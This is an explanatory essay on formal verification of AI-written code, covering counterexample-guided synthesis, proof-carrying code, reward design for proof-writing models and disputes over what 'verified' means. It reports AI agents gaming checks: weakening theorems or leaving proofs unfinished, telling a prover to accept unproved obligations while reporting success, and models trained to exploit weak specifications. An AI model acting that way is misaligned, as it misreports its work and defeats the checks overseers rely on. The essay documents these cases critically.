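If a program only ever receives 8-bit numbers, testing it on all of them is as conclusive as a proof. If it can receive inputs beyond the tested bound, someone still has to prove that no new failures appear there.

### Fitting first, then proving

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a generator proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification for all inputs. If the verifier finds an input for which the program is wrong, that input is added to the examples and the generator proposes another program.

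For division, the process might start with a single example, 17 and 5:

| Round | Proposed program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always return (3, 2) | Counterexample: 0 and 1 |
| 2 | Subtraction loop with `r > b` | Counterexample: 15 and 5 |
| 3 | Subtraction loop with `r >= b` | Proof for all inputs |

The first two programs fit every example available at the time, but only the third has a proof. Its proof obligations are the same as if somebody had written it on the first try. The process can also end without a verified program, because the verifier may time out on a correct program or the generator may never produce one.

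A language model can be the generator in this loop. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) had models infer regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings. Counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved the results, especially when similar ones were grouped. The paper concludes that such feedback can help models do more than fit examples.

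The method's name doesn't guarantee a proof, however. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, allows the verifier in this loop to be a solver, a static analyzer, a compiler or a test suite. If it is a test suite, the loop stops when the program passes the tests. The program has then been shown to meet the specification only on the tested inputs, and all its proof obligations are still open.

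### When the model supplies the proof

Some models return a program together with a proof. The proof obligations stay open until the recipient's own checker accepts the proof, because the model generated the proof too, and it can be wrong just as the program can.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described proof-carrying code. An operating-system kernel publishes a safety policy. To run code inside the kernel, an application supplies the machine code and a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't need to identify or trust whoever sent the code.

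The kernel sets the policy, and this matters just as much with AI models, because a model that chooses its own theorem can choose an easier one. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a compiler and its correctness proofs under Rinard's supervision. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and argued that this was acceptable.

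With Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, a language model can fail to complete a proof, but it can't succeed by proving a different theorem. Trivet generates the theorem from the code before and after an LLVM optimization, without using a language model. It also does the routine parts of the proof, and the model fills in the rest. Trivet accepts the result only if Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the theorem and the code's definitions are unchanged, nothing is left unproved, and the proof uses only the standard axioms.

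With proof-carrying code, the sender discharges the proof obligations, while the recipient runs the checker and remains responsible for the specification and the rest of the trusted base.

### Proving the generator or checking each output

It would be more convenient to prove the generator correct once and then accept everything it produces. CompCert shows that this is possible for compilers. The proof allows the compiler to report an error instead of producing code, so a compiler that always reports an error is verified, although useless, as Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

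The alternative is translation validation, in which a separate program called a validator compares each output with its source. Leroy shows that this can give an equally strong guarantee. If the validator is proved correct and the system rejects every output that fails validation, the compiler and validator together meet the definition of a verified compiler, even if the compiler alone is unverified.

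CompCert uses this method for register allocation, the difficult step of deciding which values to keep in the processor's few registers. Checking that no two values needed at the same time share a register is much easier than finding a good assignment. Wang and colleagues kept this method when they ported CompCert to Lean, so the allocator is not part of the trusted base.

At present, programs from a large language model have to be checked individually, because the model itself cannot be proved correct. Such a proof would have to show that, for every specification, any program the model returns is correct, and current models sometimes return incorrect programs. Even if a future model never made a mistake, somebody would still have to find a proof. A compiler proof can go through the language construct by construct, following the designers' reasons for each translation, but a model's behavior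 comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody wrote down a reason for any of them. The proof would also apply to only one version of the model.

Leroy's argument about validators avoids this problem. If a system passes a model's programs to a sound checker and returns only those the checker accepts, the whole system is a verified generator, even though nobody has proved anything about the model. With a bad model, the system returns nothing most of the time, but it still can't return a program that violates the specification.

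Trivet works this way for compiler optimizations. Liao and colleagues tested it on 148 of them, and it proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Many of the proofs hold for any bit width. Alive2 could validate only 20 of 30 loop-free cases with fixed widths.

Other systems use tests instead of a sound checker. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) presents a system in which language models and an ordinary compiler optimize code together. The system tests the optimized code, but the paper acknowledges that tests can miss errors and leaves full equivalence checking to future work. Proving that each optimized program behaves like the original therefore remains an open obligation.

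A model can also write a conventional generator, which people can then prove correct once. Rinard's compiler, Axon, combines a one-time proof with checks on each run. Claude Code wrote the basic translation to assembly code and proved it correct, so this part needs no further checking. The optimizations have no such proof. Instead, each one produces a certificate every time it runs, and a verified checker discards the result if the certificate is inadequate. Rinard chose this method because optimizations change often during development, and each change would otherwise require a new proof. The agent once wrote and deployed a new way to allocate registers within minutes, with no risk to correctness. The drawback is that a faulty optimization may do nothing for some programs.

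*ForTress* (2026) applies a similar idea to translating Fortran into Python. It turns translations that a language model makes repeatedly into fixed, executable rules and audits the rules. Because a fixed rule does the same thing every time, checking it can cover all its future uses, whereas checking one of the model's translations covers only that translation.

### *The Prover Is the Judge*

*The Prover Is the Judge*, by Philipp (2026) of the German security company secunet, describes a large project in which AI agents wrote security software in SPARK and a checker decided whether the code met its specification. The software included encryption algorithms, a chat client, and implementations of network protocols such as TLS, which protects web connections, and SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers.

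The agents wrote tests, contracts and code, ran the tests and SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, and used the errors to make repairs. The human supervisor chose between alternatives and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. In total, GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations for 77,700 lines of code:

| Software | Strongest property proved | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
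| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 | Functional correctness | 34,820 for the whole cryptographic library, including the next row |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS and LMS | Run-time safety; for LMS, also that a signature from a new key passes verification | (included above) |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 5,039 |
| TLS and chat client | Run-time safety | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for reading messages and certificates; run-time safety for handling signatures | 2,696 |
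| IKEv2, a protocol for private networks | Run-time safety | 2,039 |
| SSH | Run-time safety | 1,190 |

The total includes obligations for the hash map, whose code and contracts a person wrote, so 44,241 of the obligations concern software that agents wrote. The 34,820 for the cryptographic library cover both kinds of guarantee, and Philipp doesn't say how many belong to each. Most of the library's modules, including every post-quantum algorithm and every network protocol, have no proof that they compute the right result.

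ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and SSH together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in AI model fees. FrodoKEM took about 6 of those hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates that agents reduced the human work by a factor of 20 to 40, but this rests on a single comparison. All three cases have proofs of run-time safety only, so the figures don't show how much time or money proving functional correctness would have taken.

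Two defects remained even though every obligation had a proof. FrodoKEM encodes a message by storing a few bits in each of a series of numbers. The agent's code always stored two bits per number, which is right only for the smallest version of the algorithm. The code passed the official test cases for that version, but those for the larger versions exposed the mistake. FrodoKEM had a proof only of run-time safety, so none of its obligations required the encoding to be right, though Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification.

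The other defect was in the agent's SSH code. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. The two computers could still complete the opening exchange, because that part doesn't use the derived keys. But when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt. If the agent had tested its program only against another copy, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

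A human programmer could have made either mistake, and the proofs would have missed it too. The agents' own tests offered limited protection, because an agent that misreads a standard may repeat the misreading in its tests. Philipp therefore relies on official test cases and independent implementations, and suggests giving several agents the same standard and having them work separately.

The agents also tried to avoid some obligations. While working on the first version of ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove everything, so it told the checker to accept the remaining obligations without proof and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions, and the agent began excluding code from proof instead. Philipp still relies on instructions and human review to prevent improper exclusions, because some exclusions are legitimate, such as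 those for network connections.

Partway through the project, Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. Philipp thinks GNATprove mattered more than the choice of model. This is only an impression, since nobody ran both models on the same tasks. A weaker model might have left many more obligations open, but the ones GNATprove discharged would have been just as well proved.

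### When acceptance is the training reward

Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program such as a checker scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Metz reported in *Cyber Defence* in November 2026 that startups and large AI labs hope to verify the world's software with AI systems that write Lean, and that such systems can improve through this kind of trial and error. Metz adds that software is harder than mathematics because somebody first has to specify how each program should behave.

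Rewarding a model for producing proofs doesn't make a valid proof any less valid. But training rewards anything the checker accepts, including programs that exploit a weak specification. Suppose one training task is to divide a by b, and the postcondition omits the requirement that the remainder r be less than b. A program that returns quotient 0 and remainder a is much easier to prove correct than a loop. The model is likely to find this answer sooner, and each reward makes similar shortcuts more likely on other tasks.

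In *Re:Form* (2025), models trained to write Dafny specifications for existing code earned the verification reward by writing weak specifications that were trivial to verify, so the paper added another reward based on logical comparisons between specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward to an attempt that assumes what it should prove, changes the code, or adds an empty condition such as `ensures true`. Without the last rule, an empty specification that passed could score higher than a meaningful one that failed, and the model might learn to prefer empty ones.

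A model that can't change the specification can still learn to exploit mistakes in it. Tan trained a model to write Dafny programs for fixed specifications, and its average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan looked at the model's answers to five of these tasks. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another, for a problem about the area of a farm, contained a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model called it.

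The program that returns 0 does not solve the intended problem, while the farm program returns the result the specification requires and may be good code. However, the model learned little about programming from writing the farm program. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from shortcuts.

Tan then used ratings from an AI model to remove tasks that were too easy or had poor specifications, which left 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source. On a filtered set that also included tasks from other sources, the reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7% by the end of training. A larger model that could make up to four attempts, using the verifier's error messages, went from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract reports this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those figures come from different models with different numbers of attempts.

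Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, tried to build protection against cheating into the reward. The model receives a specification and must return it unchanged, along with a program and a proof. Before each attempt, the system fixes the number of obligations that count toward the score, so a model can't improve its score by adding trivial ones. An audit then checks whether the model changed the specification or told the verifier to accept something without proof. For division, the scores would be:

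| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Submits a correct program with a complete proof | 2 to 3 |
| Submits the loop with `r > b`, leaving one obligation unproved | 0 to 1 |
| Deletes r < b from the postcondition, after which everything verifies | −1 to 0 |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Assumes r < b instead of proving it | −2 or less |

Partial credit matters because a model learns little if every attempt scores zero. On DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, training with a partial-credit reward raised the share of tasks with a verified program from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a reward that only distinguished success from failure.

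The audit compares the submission with the specification that the system supplied, so it can't detect a mistake in that specification. It also can't show that a verified program matches some other piece of code. Ma and colleagues gave a model bug reports from real Python projects and had it write, for each one, a small verified program that captured the required behavior and a patch for the project itself. After training with help from a second model that specialized in proofs, the best results were verified programs for 88.1% of the bug reports and patches that passed the projects' withheld tests for 72.5%. The verifier never examined the patches, so the obligation to prove that each patch behaves like the verified program is still open.

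## What may be claimed when code is called verified

A company selling the system Ma and colleagues trained could advertise verified code for 88% of bug reports. The figure would be accurate, but most customers would think somebody had proved the bug fixes correct, which nobody has. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much people may claim when they call code verified. The question matters more now that AI provers let far more people produce something a checker accepts.

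### Trusting the checker instead of reading the code

On one view, code is verified when a sound checker accepts its proof, and people can then stop reading the code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects programmers to treat AI-written code the way they treat compiler-generated machine code, which hardly anybody reads. The model's mistakes don't matter, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

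Until recently, few projects could afford to prove their code correct. Kleppmann's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, about half a working day per line of C. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would, and users bear much of that cost. If AI can write the proofs, Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

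Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, takes a similar position in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Both are right about what a valid proof establishes, but the comparison with a compiler is weaker than it looks. People can ignore a compiler's output because the source code already determines what the program computes, whereas a specification usually determines much less. The division specification, for example, permits extremely slow programs, a problem anyone who read the code would notice.

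De Moura gives the example of an AI-written encryption library whose running time depends on a secret key. Tests and reviewers miss the fault and a proof catches it, but only because the specification requires constant running time. Models trained on a checker's verdict have learned to exploit weak specifications, even if a proof "cannot be gamed," as de Moura writes. Kleppmann concedes that the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

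Even a careful summary can overstate what was proved. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove a theorem about the result. De Moura introduces this as a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, a limit that de Moura later explains the AI chose because it was enough to finish the proof. The theorem is also about the new Lean code, and the evidence that this code behaves like the original C library is that it passes the C library's tests. Finally, the theorem does not require compression to make data smaller, so two programs that each return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation.

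### Verified against what?

Many people who do this work treat "verified" as short for "verified against this specification, under these assumptions." Hülsing and Oliveira (2024), in *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography*, explain that in their field the term can mean functional correctness, memory safety, constant-time code, or a proof that breaking the algorithm or protocol is as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem. A library can have any one of these properties without the others. For instance, a perfect implementation of an insecure protocol is functionally correct, but attackers can still read the messages.

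The same ambiguity affects reports about AI provers. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, described asking a model to formalize a software kit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bugs are real and the result is good news, but that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence from hearing that someone has formally verified a system.

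One of the largest current claims depends heavily on its qualifications. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* (2026), Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, into specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, about two per library, would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most phones and servers have ARM or Intel-type processors.

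These are narrow properties, but proving them was useful. The work uncovered an error in an image decoder that appears only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary fuzzing would probably not have reached. RBC-Ukraine also reports that Anthropic itself limits the guarantees to the properties, inputs and assumptions named in each proof, and shortening the claim to "123 verified libraries" would omit those limits.

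I think this second view is right that "verified" always means "verified against some specification," but a developer can use that definition to excuse any bug by saying it was outside the specification. The definition helps users only if they can find the specification and the assumptions, and if the information they find is accurate. The published status table for libcrux, for example, was not accurate.

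### Mathematical programs and physical machines

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argues that the term is used equivocally for algorithms and running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so its properties can be proved by deduction. A program running on a computer is a physical cause of physical effects, which deduction cannot guarantee. On this view, no method of guaranteeing a program's performance can be completely reliable, even in theory.

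Six months later, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) replied in the same journal with *Editorial Process Verification*, calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that Fetzer had ignored published work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. They also pointed out that his argument would count against most of theoretical computer science.

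Fetzer replied in the same pages that Hoare and Dijkstra had made the promise in their writings, though not in those words. In 1969 Hoare had looked forward to proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware design that would leave only the reliability of the electronics in doubt. Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the objection was to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

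Once both sides had explained themselves, they disagreed mainly about what verifiers had claimed. Fetzer's logical point, that a proof can't guarantee what a physical machine will do, still stands, and better checkers don't weaken it. If a memory fault changes r from 12 to 13 while the division loop is running, the program returns the wrong remainder even though the theorem is still true. But the same point applies to the calculations behind a bridge, and engineers still rely on those even though steel can have flaws. Since 1988, mathematical models have come to follow the machine more closely, and some proofs now cover individual processor instructions.

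Brian Cantwell Smith had described a different gap in 1985, in *The Limits of Correctness*. A specification depends on somebody's model of the world, and a proof about the program doesn't show that this model is right, even when a machine has checked the proof. Smith's example is an American early-warning system that reported a missile attack in October 1960 after its radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Such a system could make this mistake and still meet its specification exactly, if the specification didn't account for the moon. Writing about the startups now trying to verify the world's software, Metz similarly says that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

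### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1989 exchange, both Fetzer and Ardis et al. cited Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher who had worked on proofs about VIPER, a 32-bit processor. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, had designed VIPER for safety-critical equipment. Its promoters presented VIPER as a commercial microprocessor with a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to that specification.

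The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail, and the evidence linking them varied:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From the specification of each instruction to a model of the main steps in executing it | Cohn's machine-checked proof |
| From the specification to a model of the chip's main components | Cohn's machine-checked proof, only partly finished |
| From the components to the logic gates | Mostly simulation of systematically chosen cases |
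| From the logic gates to the manufactured chip | Ordinary engineering checks and tests |

In her 1989 paper on the notion of proof in hardware verification, Cohn acknowledged that logical reasoning cannot be applied to a physical device or a person's intention, so a proof can only relate one description to another.

Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence for damages in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof had misrepresented the chip. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before the court could hear it, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a dispute about computer proofs would reach the courts, and MacKenzie later included the case in a history of the field.

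The dispute didn't depend on finding a mistake in Cohn's proofs. Buyers who read "a proof that the chip conforms" could not tell that the proof stopped well above the logic gates. A description that matched the table above would have made that limit clear.

### Proofs that nobody reads

The oldest of the main objections comes from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue there that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have listened to the argument, restated it, generalized it and used it elsewhere without running into trouble. Proofs of programs, they say, are too long and dull for this, so people can only believe them blindly or not at all. The paper concludes that program verification is "bound to fail."

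Its examples show how unreliable unchecked proofs can be. Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in each other's work. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group had supported the American result.

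Some programmers agreed. One, who had spent ten years on statistical software, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that they could not recall a single case in which a correctness proof would have been useful. The programmer also distinguished errors in the code from errors in the specification. Leslie Lamport disagreed in his own *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on his letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but objects that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive supporters wanted. Thirty years after the paper, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social activity and argued that formal verification could make the collaboration easier.

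Machine checking has greatly weakened the part of the objection that concerns mistakes in reasoning. If the American and Japanese groups had written their proofs in Lean, the checker would have rejected at least one proof or shown that the groups had started from different definitions. De Millo and colleagues mention that in 1945 *Time* announced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis that turned out to be wrong. Even mathematicians now rely on machine checking. Nobody can read the 2026 proof, and Hindustan Times describes the result from Lean's checker as the closest thing to confirmation anyone could offer. People can scrutinize the kernel instead, and their work benefits every proof it checks.

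The paper's abstract also gives the inevitability of change as a reason for doubt, and change is still a problem. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes SPARK code for copying memory that had a complete proof seven years earlier. The code has not changed, but the latest version of the prover can no longer complete the proof. Repairing the proof by hand would have taken several days, so Ochem had an AI agent do it.

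Machine checking has weakened the abstract's third reason, the complexity of specifications, the least, so the slow process of reading, questioning and reusing specifications still matters. An outsider who read libcrux's specification found mistakes that no checker had reported.

If a model writes the specification and nobody reads it, the original objection applies in full, because people then have to trust both the proof and the theorem blindly. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warned in 2026 that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. The same article quotes Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects with its own tests. Wilson sells testing and Proofcraft sells verification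 expertise, so each has a commercial interest in the warning. But evidence supports Andronick and Klein, since models shown faulty code have sometimes copied its faults into the specification.

### What certification standards accept

Certification standards have to state in advance how much a proof counts as evidence. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and its 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how formal analysis can replace some of the usual reviews and tests. The applicant must justify that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and must describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. A proof about source code can count as evidence about the compiled program only if the applicant also shows that compilation preserves the property. Some tests still have to run on the target computer.

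The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, traditionally has seven assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the product's security functions and a formal account of its design, with a proof that the design matches the specification. It doesn't require a proof about the source code, so an EAL7 rating alone doesn't mean that anyone has proved the code correct. Evaluators compare the code with the design less formally, test the product and try to break into it.

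Both standards treat a proof as one piece of evidence about a particular product, alongside tests and with its assumptions stated. This is close to the second view of what "verified" means, and a developer can follow the same approach without applying for a certificate.

### A form for an exact claim

An exact claim needs seven entries. The table fills them in for an imaginary first release of the division program, written in Dafny with 32-bit numbers. The last column gives an error a reader could make if the entry were missing.

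| Entry | Division program | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program and version | Release 1.0, the loop that subtracts b once per pass; a hash identifies the exact source file | Thinking that the proof covers release 1.1, which subtracts ten divisors at a time and can overflow |
| Property | Functional correctness, termination and run-time safety for all permitted inputs; running time not covered | Thinking that the result is right when the proof covers only run-time safety, or that the program is safe to use on secret numbers |
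| Specification and reviewers | Requires b > 0; guarantees a = b·q + r and r < b. Two named people reviewed it before seeing the code | Thinking that the remainder is always less than b when the postcondition omits this |
| Assumptions | Callers never pass b = 0; the verifier, compiler, operating system and processor work correctly | Calling the program with b = 0, which makes it run forever |
| Tool versions | Dafny 4.9.1 with the solver Z3 4.12.1, and the exact command | Taking a failed proof in a newer version for a fault in the program |
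| Open or admitted items | None; `dafny audit` lists no assumptions | Thinking that somebody proved r < b when the programmer assumed it |
| Other tests | The compiled program gave the right answer for all 65,280 permitted pairs below 256 and for 10 million random 32-bit pairs | Thinking that somebody has run the compiled program when nobody has |

Suppose the release notes say only "formally verified with Dafny." The same words could describe any of these programs:

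- The correct loop, with the full specification.
- The loop that stops too early, with no postcondition.
- A program that always returns quotient 0 and remainder a, with a postcondition that omits r < b.
- The loop that stops too early, with the full postcondition and the line `assume {:axiom} r < b` at the end.

Dafny can accept all four programs, but only the first divides correctly. Readers can see what is wrong with the second and third from the entry for the specification, and with the fourth from the entry for admitted items. Leaving out either entry is therefore more misleading than leaving out the tool versions, which matter mainly to someone who wants to repeat the proof.

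The entry for reviewers should list their names and what each of them looked at, because "Reviewed by experts" could mean that somebody skimmed a model's summary of the formulas. If a model wrote the specification and no person has read it, the entry should include that fact.

News reports often drop the qualifications on a claim. Google DeepMind's researchers said that Signal's core cryptographic code provides the protections "our experts specified," according to ETV Bharat, while Tom's Hardware summarized the result as "meaning Signal is safe." This summary extends the claim from the core cryptographic code to the whole app, and from the specified protections to safety from every kind of danger, including ones that nobody tried to rule out.

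A developer can avoid most of this by supplying a short version that states the main limits. For the division program, it could read: "For all 32-bit numbers a and b with b > 0, release 1.0 returns the correct quotient and remainder. Dafny 4.9.1 accepted the proof with no admitted steps. The proof doesn't cover the compiler or the running time." The short version can link to the full form for the rest. A build script can fill in the version, the tools and the admitted items each time the code changes. If the specification changes, the script should leave the reviewers' names blank until somebody has read the new one.
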